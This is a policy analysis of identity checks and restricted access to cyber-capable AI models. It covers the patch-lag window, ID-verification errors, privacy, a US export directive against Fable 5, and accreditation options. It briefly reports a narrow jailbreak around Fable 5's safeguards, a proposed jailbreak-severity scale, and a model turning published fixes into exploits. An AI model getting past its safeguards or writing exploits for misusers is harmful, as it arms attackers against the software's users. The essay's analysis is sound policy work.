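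For this to work, defenders must find the flaw, write the fix and install it on people's computers before the lag ends. If these steps take one month, one month and three months, the five-month total fits within a seven-month lag but not a four-month one. Installation is often the slowest step, particularly in hospitals or factories that can't easily stop their machines for an update.

A fix can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish corrected code before they send the update to users. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack users who don't have the update yet. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits, which it did for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. A large defensive search therefore gives many new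 clues to attackers who have no access to the restricted model.

Faster updates would reduce this problem. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after two models completed AISI's hardest test, the NCSC advised organizations to install fixes within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. But the NCSC says basic good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The victims often had years to fix the weaknesses that were exploited, so a few more months probably wouldn't have helped them much. The delay mainly protects organizations that are ready to use it, and software companies whose fixes reach customers automatically.

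David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organizations can't yet rely on autonomous defences. That makes a delay more valuable, but it also means defenders will get less done in each month of delay.

### Whether restrictions push people to unmonitored models

The opposing argument is that an identity check mainly burdens people who obey the rules, such as security researchers who have to fill in forms and wait, because criminals can download a free model instead. Lawfare found a version of this argument persuasive in the dispute over Mythos, because free models had become extremely useful for organizing attacks. It cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting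 flaws.

Honest users can also switch to open-weight models, and so can governments that fear losing access. These models appeal to them because the data stays on their own computers and no supplier can change or withdraw the model.

Displacement also has a cost that the estimate above leaves out. A misuser on a closed model leaves records that the developer can investigate. On a downloaded model, the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught would have been visible only to its victims. Suppose monitoring would have ended a share m of misuse for good. The additional share that the identity check prevents is then:

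n × s × (1 − d − m)

With n at 0.5, s at 0.6, d at 0.9 and m at 0.3, the result is −6%, so the check does more harm than good. Lowering d to 0.5 changes the result to +6%.

The negative result depends on monitoring having a more lasting effect than the check, for example because it leads to an arrest. If the developer only bans the misusers it catches, they can also switch to an open-weight model. If they do so as often as the people the check stops, the formula becomes n × s × (1 − d) × (1 − m), which is never negative and gives about 2% when d is 0.9. Since developers can mostly only ban people, the check probably doesn't increase misuse overall, but it leaves investigators with less information about the people who switch.

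Whether a restriction is worth the burden therefore depends on the particular ability. Restricting Fable 5 because of the software flaws it found in June 2026 had little point, since the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find them too. Writing full exploits for a modern browser was a better candidate for restriction in July, when Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a different and apparently easier test, on which Kimi K3 had scored 33%. The best open-weight models are thus improving quickly at the same kind of work, and running Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would show how useful that restriction still is.

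## Who is shut out, and what verification costs users

Every identity check turns away some honest people. They can fail because of their documents, country, income or employer, or because the software makes a mistake.

| Obstacle | Who it stops | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted identity document | People with no official ID, or only a digital or temporary one | Obtain a physical card or passport |
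| Unsupported country | Daybreak applicants in regions where OpenAI doesn't offer it | Keep using ChatGPT with ordinary safeguards |
| No registered business | Independent testers who want to develop exploits | Register a company and build up a record |
| Failed face or document match | Anyone, but some groups more often | Try again, if the developer allows it |
| No paid plan or hardware key | People with little money | Pay, or keep the ordinary safeguards |
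| No professional credentials | Self-taught researchers and new firms | Earn a certificate or a public credit for finding a flaw |
| No authorization from an employer | University researchers and company staff | Ask and wait |

OpenAI also turns down Daybreak applicants under 18, and governments sometimes order developers to exclude people by nationality.

### People without the right document

According to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, more than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity. Over half are children whose births were not registered and who are unlikely to be applicants for a cybersecurity programme. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries now have an ID. The main exception is Sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80% of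 adults have one, and in nine countries the figure is below 70%.

In some countries, women are less likely than men to have an ID, with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in Niger. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, an older edition of the same research, asked adults in low-income countries why they had no ID. The most common reasons were the paperwork required (46%), the distance to a registration office (44%) and the cost (40%).

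Lacking any ID probably excludes few people who would otherwise pay for a leading AI model, but having the wrong kind may exclude more. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse temporary paper IDs, so someone who has just renewed a driving licence may have to wait for the card. OpenAI also lists a mismatch between an applicant's details and their account or documents as a common reason for failure, which could affect people who have changed their name or whose name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Because each person can verify only one account or organization, a consultant who uses a passport to verify a client's organization may be unable to verify their own.

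Individuals who want Daybreak must also pay for a plan and a hardware key. If the plan costs $20 a month and the key costs $30, the first year costs $270. A researcher in a rich country might recover that from one bug bounty, but it could be a month's pay for someone in a poorer country. Buyers can also waste money on the wrong key, since OpenAI currently rejects two TrustKey models.

### When the software rejects the right person

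The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the federal government, tested how often identity checks reject genuine users. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people. Participants used their own phones to photograph an ID and take a selfie with each of five commercial products, in random order. The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

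One product, which rejected 15.8% of people overall, rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often. These figures are for a single attempt, because nobody told participants whether they had passed. They also leave out people who abandoned the study, some of whom may have struggled with the technology. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists vendors the GSA used in the study. Persona, the vendor for OpenAI and Anthropic, isn't among them, so the results don't show how often it makes such mistakes.

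Tests by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2025 found an even wider range. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 5 of 16 systems for matching a selfie to an ID met all the department's goals, while three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine pairs. Checking the ID itself was harder. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of seven products rejected over 97% of genuine IDs, while the most lenient rejected only 0.6% but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. The product a developer chooses can therefore affect honest applicants more than the developer's written rules do.

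The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared groups on a much larger scale, running 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). False rejection rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. With lower-quality photographs from border crossings, false rejections were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. With standardized police photographs, Black and white Americans had the lowest rates. Image quality explains much of these differences, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the example of a camera that underexposes dark skin.

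The rate of false matches, in which face recognition software accepts the wrong person, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. Most algorithms made more false matches for East Asian, East African and West African faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men. These errors don't shut anyone out, but they make it easier for an impostor to use a passport stolen from someone in a group with a higher rate.

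Even a low error rate affects many people. If a developer wrongly rejects 2% of 1,000,000 honest applicants, it shuts out 20,000 people. The overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose one-sixth of the applicants belong to a group with a rejection rate of 4.5%, and the rate for everyone else is 1.5%. The overall rate is still 2%, but that group accounts for 7,500 of the 20,000 rejections, more than twice its share of the applicants.

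Retries can correct many of these mistakes. At the best rate in the GSA's test, 105,000 of the million would fail a first attempt. If failures were independent, about 11,000 would also fail a second attempt, and about 1,200 would fail a third. The real numbers would be higher, because a worn photograph on a card is likely to cause the same failure each time.

### What happens after a rejection

OpenAI's support staff can't reverse or explain a failed check, and only some applicants get a retry or an appeal, so an honest person may have no way to correct a mistake.

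OpenAI removed individuals from Daybreak Blue because of its own verification error. It apologized, but they had to reapply under its current rules with no guarantee of approval. Anyone approved before the hardware-key requirement might therefore need a key to regain access. OpenAI doesn't say how many people lost access, or whether the error had let in people it should have refused.

*ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a complaint from a user who claimed to be a top-tier customer. The user said their projects had stopped because of an unexplained denial with no chance to retry, and they were considering moving to a competitor. This is an example of what can happen, but such complaints can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people whose verification goes smoothly have little reason to post.

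Anthropic gives people more chances, through retries, staff review, reapplication and an appeal form for banned accounts. It also presents the identity check as a form of appeal. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesperson says the new policy applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. They may avoid a suspension by proving who they are. This is gentler than an immediate ban, but someone Anthropic has flagged by mistake must hand over a passport or other accepted ID to clear their name, and people without one can't do so.

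Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that Anthropic will find it hard to defend the fairness of appeals among so many users. Reviewing them properly needn't take much staff time, though. If all 20,000 people in the example appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs for a year.

Reviewers would also let in some misusers. Suppose the check rejects 20,000 honest people and 50 misusers, all of them appeal, and reviewers approve 80% of the honest people and 20% of the misusers. The reviewers would then restore access to 16,000 honest people and admit 10 misusers. That seems worthwhile for an ordinary API model with its safeguards on. For a model that writes exploits on request, ten misusers may be too many, and a slower review that requires stronger evidence would make more sense.

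### Academics whose universities don't respond

A researcher can meet the developer's requirements and still be unable to start work. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls this the "authorization gap" and looks for it in ten academic access programmes as they stood on September 19, 2026. One was Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, but most offered free seats, credits or computing time.

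Nine of the ten stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements but found only three across all ten. The rules were much less clear about what happens after approval:

- Six programmes didn't say how long access would last.
- Seven published no measure of whether people used their access or what they achieved.
- Eight or nine left it unclear whether a researcher could begin without further action by their institution.

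Lavinda had AI models code the documents in two separate passes. The last of these findings is the weakest, because the two passes agreed on only half the programmes.

Lavinda also describes seeking approval at a US university, where policy required staff to contact the technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team and asked whether supervised students could use it with public data. Lavinda got an automated ticket but no substantive reply within 18 days, and the university still hadn't answered when the study came out. One case can't show how common such delays are, and the university may have been considering the request internally.

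Delays in approving research can shorten the time a scientist has to use the access. Verification under Anthropic's life sciences programme normally lasts a year, but only about six months for high-risk work. If a university took 60 days to approve high-risk research after verification, the scientist would lose about a third of that period. A university with a software contract and an established review process could probably approve the work sooner than a small college handling its first request, so the college's scientists would have less time to use the same access.

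### Independent researchers and defenders in poorer countries

Independent researchers have no employer to ask, so they avoid this delay, but they normally can't get the permissions that both companies reserve for organizations. Open-source maintainers often work as volunteers, and money may be a bigger problem for them than permission. Anthropic already lets anyone use its latest public models to look for flaws in source code, but maintainers must pay for the tokens.

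In August 2026 Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, after earlier donations of $4 million. The credits go to organizations that help maintainers, starting with a few large grants, so a volunteer benefits only if one of these organizations works on their project. The credits also don't relax any safeguards, so a maintainer who wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable still needs verification.

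A security firm in a poorer country might have to pay for foreign certificates, show records that a local register doesn't put online, and apply from a region that Daybreak doesn't cover. Each requirement seems reasonable for a firm in London or New York, but together they could exclude most of the qualified firms in a small market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish approvals by country, so the size of this effect is unknown.

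These defenders may benefit more from finished products than from direct access. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital could then receive a suggested fix without passing a verification check, if it could afford the tool. The alternative is an open-weight model, which requires no one's approval but is usually some months behind the leading models.

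### Whether AI companies choose the winners

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the industry's best tools. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets a company earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to sell to everyone.

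Approval could give a firm a large advantage. If two firms bid for the same penetration test and only one has Daybreak Red, that firm may be able to offer a lower price. Judging by OpenAI's test of the two tiers, it can automate advanced work that its rival must do by hand or with a weaker model. If OpenAI refused the rival without giving a reason, the rival may not know what to improve.

Anthropic also competes with some of the companies that need its approval. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan code, and other companies may want to use Mythos in their own security products. There's no public evidence that Anthropic has rejected anyone to protect its product. But it has a reason to favour itself, and outsiders can't check its individual decisions.

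Both companies now have tiers for individuals, and Anthropic accepts applications for Mythos instead of relying only on partners it selects. These changes, along with the credits, address much of the complaint that ordinary defenders cannot get access.

They do less for competition among companies that sell security products. Anthropic still decides which partners may build Mythos into their products, and a start-up it turns down must compete with those partners. OpenAI's rival models limit that power, as do open-weight models that arrive a few months later, but a few months may be long enough for a partner to win a large contract. Axios left open whether approved users would build products that others can't match, and nobody appears to have measured this yet.

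### What identity vendors keep

A person who passes a check with Persona gives up data that includes an image of their identity document, its number and their date of birth, according to a list from Anthropic that Biometric Update quotes in *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, adds that Anthropic may collect a template of the person's facial geometry, the measurements that software uses to compare faces. Some US states may treat this template as biometric information, which their privacy laws protect.

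Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its guidance for applicants how long Persona keeps their data. The longer it does, the more harm a breach can cause. An intruder could take 3 million people's records from a vendor that checks 1 million people a year and keeps their documents for three years, but only about 19,000 if the vendor deletes them after seven days.

In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 files from Persona's software on a publicly accessible server. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the files described 269 possible checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files contained the same code that every user's device already receives, and that clients don't necessarily use all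 the checks. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* quotes Persona as saying that the domain held no customer data.

In 2025, intruders accessed the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat service, through a contractor called 5CA. Discord said the breach affected people who had contacted its customer support or safety teams. Appeals can create the same risk if staff copy documents into an ordinary support system. Anthropic's reviewers avoid this by examining the images on Persona's platform.

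Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* describes a report that counted 88 incidents and names Persona among the vendors involved. In 41 of the incidents, the leaked data included documents, selfies or biometric data, which people can't change as they would a password. The list isn't a good measure of how often such data leaks, and some reports are disputed, including one that the vendor IDMerit contests in Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*.

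Users lose anonymity even if no vendor has a breach. Many already pay with a card in their own name, but a verified account links their requests to a government document. For certain models, Anthropic also requires data storage for some business customers who normally don't allow it. A court could then order the company to hand over records of what a particular person asked. This could deter a journalist investigating a security service, or a researcher who reports flaws under a pseudonym because companies have threatened to sue.

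Forrester expects some users to switch to AI services that don't ask for identification or to run models on their own computers. They would keep their privacy but probably have to use a weaker model.

### Fairer ways to verify people

A university or employer could instead vouch for its staff. The developer would verify the institution once and receive only confirmation that each user belongs to it and has permission to do the work. People without a passport could take part, and the developer would hold fewer documents. But users would depend on the institution to answer their requests. Lavinda recommends that universities publish whom to ask, what evidence to provide, when to expect a decision and how to appeal. Access programmes should also report how many recipients start using the model and how long that takes.

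Institutional verification doesn't help people who work alone, and it still gives the developer or institution a record of each user. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for checks that reduce how much sensitive data outside companies receive or store. A credential that reveals only a person's eligibility could do this:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a government or professional body, checks the person's evidence and puts a signed credential on their phone.
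2. The developer asks for one fact, such as whether the person is an accredited tester.
3. The phone reveals that fact and keeps the person's name and date of birth hidden.
4. The developer confirms the issuer's signature without receiving a copy of any document.

To let a phone prove one fact about a person without revealing the others, the issuer combines each fact with a different random number, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. The phone later reveals one fact and its random number. The developer recalculates the hash and checks that it's on the signed list. The other random numbers stay secret, so the developer can't work out the hidden facts by guessing. If the phone used the same list everywhere, companies could recognize it and track the person, so the issuer can supply many single-use lists.

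A related method could enforce one account per person without using a name. The phone would produce a code that is always the same for OpenAI but different for Anthropic. OpenAI could permanently ban that code, but the two companies couldn't combine their records.

The developer would no longer have the name that makes a verified user accountable. The issuer could keep the name and release it only under a court order, which would protect honest users but slow an urgent investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic currently do not accept digital IDs, and the World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital ID that works for online transactions, so developers would have to keep accepting physical documents.

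Published criteria would be easier to introduce. Anthropic already publishes what evidence a penetration-testing firm needs, and a criminal who reads the list still has to obtain the accreditation. Developers have better reasons to keep their fraud signals secret, because people can often avoid a signal they know about. They could still publish how many people they reject, by country and by reason. Grother and colleagues also advise organizations to use their own images to measure their algorithm's errors. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published such a test of Persona's checks.

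An appeal body outside the developer would matter most when the developer competes with the applicant or won't explain its decision. The body would need to see the evidence, meet a deadline and have the power to order a new check. No leading AI developer appears to offer outside appeals for verification decisions.

Developers could also accept a wider range of evidence. Anthropic could offer a smaller version of Red Team Access to individuals with a CVE credit, with closer monitoring and a low limit on use. A self-taught researcher in Lagos could then qualify by finding and reporting a flaw, without registering a company. A CVE credit is better evidence of skill than of honesty. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, claimed to have earned real bug bounties. Anthropic would therefore have to rely heavily on monitoring to catch misuse.

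## Governments and the power to decide who is trusted

An outside appeal body or a government order can overrule a developer's choice of customers. The US government issued such an order against Anthropic in June 2026. It also reviewed the names of OpenAI's first customers for a new model, and now helps assess applicants for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier. No developer had agreed on public criteria with the government for any of these decisions.

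### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government sent it an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive banned access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

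The ban could reach people in the United States because US law recognizes "deemed exports". If a company gives a foreign national in Texas access to controlled technology, that counts as an export to the person's home country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

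Anthropic complied but objected. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that recalling models for such findings would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

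The Amazon report behind the directive listed software flaws and, more seriously, one case in which Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government may have had other reasons to act. GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* reports a wider concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, mentions reports that China had already gained access to Mythos. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell how much these concerns mattered.

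The directive named particular models, so some similar capabilities remained available. According to Techzine, some members of Project Glasswing could still use the older Mythos Preview.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that there were more than 100 of them. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards, likely because officials could review 100 named organizations but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5. If so, officials gave more weight to knowing who the users were than to the model's safeguards.

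The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic lists include giving officials early access to models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research.

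Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

The June technique would probably have scored near zero on the first measure. A scale like this would at least have given the two sides a shared way to argue about the finding before anyone lost access.

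### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic would have needed more than an ordinary identity check to obey the directive without a shutdown. It accepts driving licences, but most US licences don't show whether the holder is a citizen. A passport does, but only about half of Americans have one. If a developer had 10 million American users and asked each for a passport, about 5 million would lose access until they found other proof. A birth certificate would show where they were born but has no photograph to compare with a selfie.

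Business customers are even harder to check, because a developer usually verifies the company and not each employee. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which foreign staff could reach the two models, including through internal tools that pass requests on automatically. A foreign employee might use Fable 5 every day through a sales program without having an Anthropic account.

A developer that had solved these problems could have kept its American customers online, but that would also have made the ban easier to sustain. The shutdown hurt US companies, which had strong reason to press for a quick reversal. If only foreigners had lost access, pressure within the United States would probably have been weaker. Better identity records therefore protect people outside the targeted group, but they also make it politically easier to exclude everyone in it.

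Nationality is also very weak evidence of what a particular person intends. Suppose 60 million of a model's 100 million users are foreign nationals, as are 90 of its 100 serious misusers. A perfectly enforced ban on foreign nationals would shut out roughly 670,000 honest people for every misuser it stopped. In practice, some of those 90 could still get in with an API key stolen from an American, as the hacktivist who attacked European political parties did with other customers' keys.

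If a developer keeps only the result of an identity check and deletes the user's nationality, its records are less useful to a government that wants to sort users by nationality. This protects users against a sudden order, though the government could then require the developer to collect nationality in future. The identity checks that Anthropic introduced a week after Fable 5 returned apply to only a small group of users, so the company probably still couldn't sort most of its customers by nationality.

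### Early access and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects the most sensitive US networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

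The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, which would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The White House text counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a delay before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an earlier version had a 90-day period, which the government shortened after lobbying.

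The order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off the list of partners couldn't use the order to challenge its exclusion. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but notes how much lasting structure it creates. The order does direct the Department of Homeland Security to make AI security tools easier to get for some smaller defenders, namely rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

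OpenAI went through an improvised version of this process before the agencies had finished designing it. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. Quartz (2026) reports that the public release on July 9 followed the administration's approval.

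For those 13 days, government clearance controlled access to high-compute modes. GPT-5.6 introduced the "max" reasoning setting and an "ultra" mode that divides work among subagents, and nobody outside the preview could use either. But the restriction applied to the whole GPT-5.6 family, including short questions to Luna, the cheapest model, as well as long runs on Sol. It therefore provides no evidence about identity checks that apply only to heavy use.

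OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical, its highest cybersecurity rating. In September it released GPT-6 Astra broadly even though Astra had reached Critical. Stronger safeguards may explain why the more dangerous model had the wider release, but outsiders can't check this against a classified threshold.

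### Government review of applicants

The US government's most direct role in an identity check is helping to review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published which part of the decision the government makes, or whether officials can veto an applicant Anthropic would accept.

In October 2026 Anthropic listed reasons for refusing an organization across the whole programme. Some concern the applicant's own work or security, but others are largely outside its control, including the laws of the country where it operates and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. A careful testing firm could therefore be refused because its government can demand its cooperation. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement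 customers.

Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models, while newcomers face the full review. A foreign newcomer may also worry about having to explain what it needs to test and why the lower tier isn't enough, because the explanation could reveal something about the weak points of its country's power grid to US officials.

### Which customer checks the law requires

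Laws in the United States, the European Union and China give developers different reasons to identify customers. Chinese law comes closest to requiring identity checks directly.

| Place | Binding | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sanctions law; export licences where the government demands them | Most developers' identity checks; early government access; a 2024 rule for cloud companies |
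| European Union | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | The code of practice, which gives vetting users as one option |
| China | Public generative AI services must verify users' real identities | The national online ID, one of several ways to verify |

US sanctions law forbids companies to serve certain people, organizations and governments, and the Treasury can penalize a company that does so by mistake. This gives developers a strong reason to screen customers' names, though the law doesn't require a passport and a selfie. Export controls can suddenly impose a duty like the one Anthropic faced in June. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to identify their customers.

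The US government has come closer to a general identity rule for cloud computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models, an idea close to one Egan and Heim had put forward in 2023. The department hadn't finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, which suggests that a general duty to report still wasn't in force. The 2024 proposal was about renting computers on which customers run their own software, so it probably wouldn't have covered somebody who only sends prompts to a developer's model.

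Other US bills would give the government more power over models without directly requiring checks on users. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care could make identity checks common even if the law didn't mention them, because a developer that skipped them might struggle to convince a court that it had been careful. Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these bills by early December.

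In the EU, the AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of how much compute customers later use to run it. The developer must assess and reduce the risks but can choose how. The code of practice, published in July 2025, lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it in another way.

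China's rules are much more direct. Since January 2023, companies that offer the public software for generating text, images or sound have had to verify users' real identities, for example with a mobile or identity card number. Phone companies must register their customers, so a phone number can usually be traced to a named person. The verification rule exists largely to make people answerable for what they publish, and it applies to weak models as well as strong ones. It doesn't cover people abroad who download Chinese open-weight models.

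None of these rules bases an identity check on how much inference compute a customer uses. A developer that wanted a spending threshold would have to set its own.

### Whether states should set the rules

Governments have information that developers lack. An intelligence agency may know that a properly registered security consultancy is a front for a foreign military, which checking a business register wouldn't reveal. MiniMax's shell company shows how useful that knowledge could be. Developers also earn money from the customers they approve, while the victims of an attack suffer most of the harm from a bad decision. A government has a responsibility to those victims that a company doesn't.

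The June directive is poor evidence for this argument, because the only publicly described finding came from Amazon, and weaker models could reproduce it. The government's own testers at CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after Anthropic changed them. The government may have better evidence that it has kept secret, but its decision is hard to judge without an explanation.

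Governments also have interests of their own. In *Cut Off*, an essay written shortly before the directive, Leicht points out that an agency such as the NSA may know of unrepaired software flaws that it wants to keep using. It could then gain from seeing a new model first and delaying access for the defenders who would repair those flaws. Leicht also expects the United States to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, as it has done with trade and intelligence.

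Roytburg and Nolan report similar criticism from within the United States. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the use of existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, describes an informal system without consistent rules. Without published criteria or an appeals process, officials could favour one company's customers over another's, and the customers who were denied access would have no way to prove it.

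The June cases don't establish favouritism, though it is a reasonable worry. The government ordered Anthropic to act but only asked OpenAI, and Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time. But both companies had to hold back their strongest models, and both could release them within three weeks. RUSI's argument about bargaining power is more convincing. A company that negotiates alone, particularly one the government has already labelled a supply-chain risk, can't easily refuse a "voluntary" request. If every developer followed the same published standard, each could cite it when officials asked for more.

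The effect on allies was immediate. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. CEPA quotes Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that Europe couldn't keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". At the G7 summit that month, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA warns that Washington could withdraw this privilege at any time, which gives allies a reason to look for alternatives.

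RUSI lists several alternatives, including a planned British model and a Singaporean programme built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. But Europe had announced its plan for technological independence before the directive, and other national projects were already under way. The directive strengthened the case for these projects but did not cause them. Nobody has measured how many customers have left. If many move to open-weight models, US officials will have less influence over who uses advanced AI.

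### Companies, laws and independent accreditors

Anthropic and OpenAI currently each decide who gets relaxed safeguards, with the US government involved in Anthropic's top tier. This lets the companies act quickly. Anthropic rewrote its tiers in October and can change its evidence rules again when a new model appears. But a Polish firm that tests power grids, for example, would have to meet two sets of requirements to get relaxed safeguards from both companies, and either could refuse it without an independent review.

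A law could require developers and officials to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons and allow an appeal. RUSI cites the EU's AI Act as an example of published powers because it sets out when regulators may demand information from a developer or evaluate a model. A government could still use secret intelligence if a judge examined it in private, as US courts can in sanctions cases. But laws change slowly. If legislators wrote a list of restricted abilities into a law, open-weight models might match those abilities before it took effect. It would be safer to put the procedure in the law and let an agency update the list. A law could still be unfair to foreigners. Congress could openly exclude the Polish firm, whose employees have no vote in US elections.

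An independent accreditor would examine the firm once and issue a certificate that several developers accept. CREST already does something similar for penetration testers, and Anthropic accepts its accreditation as evidence. The accreditor wouldn't compete with the firm. It could ask the Polish grid operator whether the firm has permission to test its systems, and it could hear appeals.

A single accreditor would also make its mistakes count everywhere. Suppose every reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of honest firms and wrongly approves 10% of dishonest ones:

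| | Two developers decide independently | Both rely on one accreditor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest firm shut out of both | 1% | 10% |
| Dishonest firm admitted by at least one | 19% | 10% |
| Dishonest firm admitted by both | 1% | 10% |

An accreditor could justify that risk only by making fewer errors than developers do, or by correcting its errors quickly on appeal. It would also need funding. If applicants paid, it would have a reason to approve them, and if developers paid, it might avoid offending its largest funder. A levy on all large developers would weaken both incentives.

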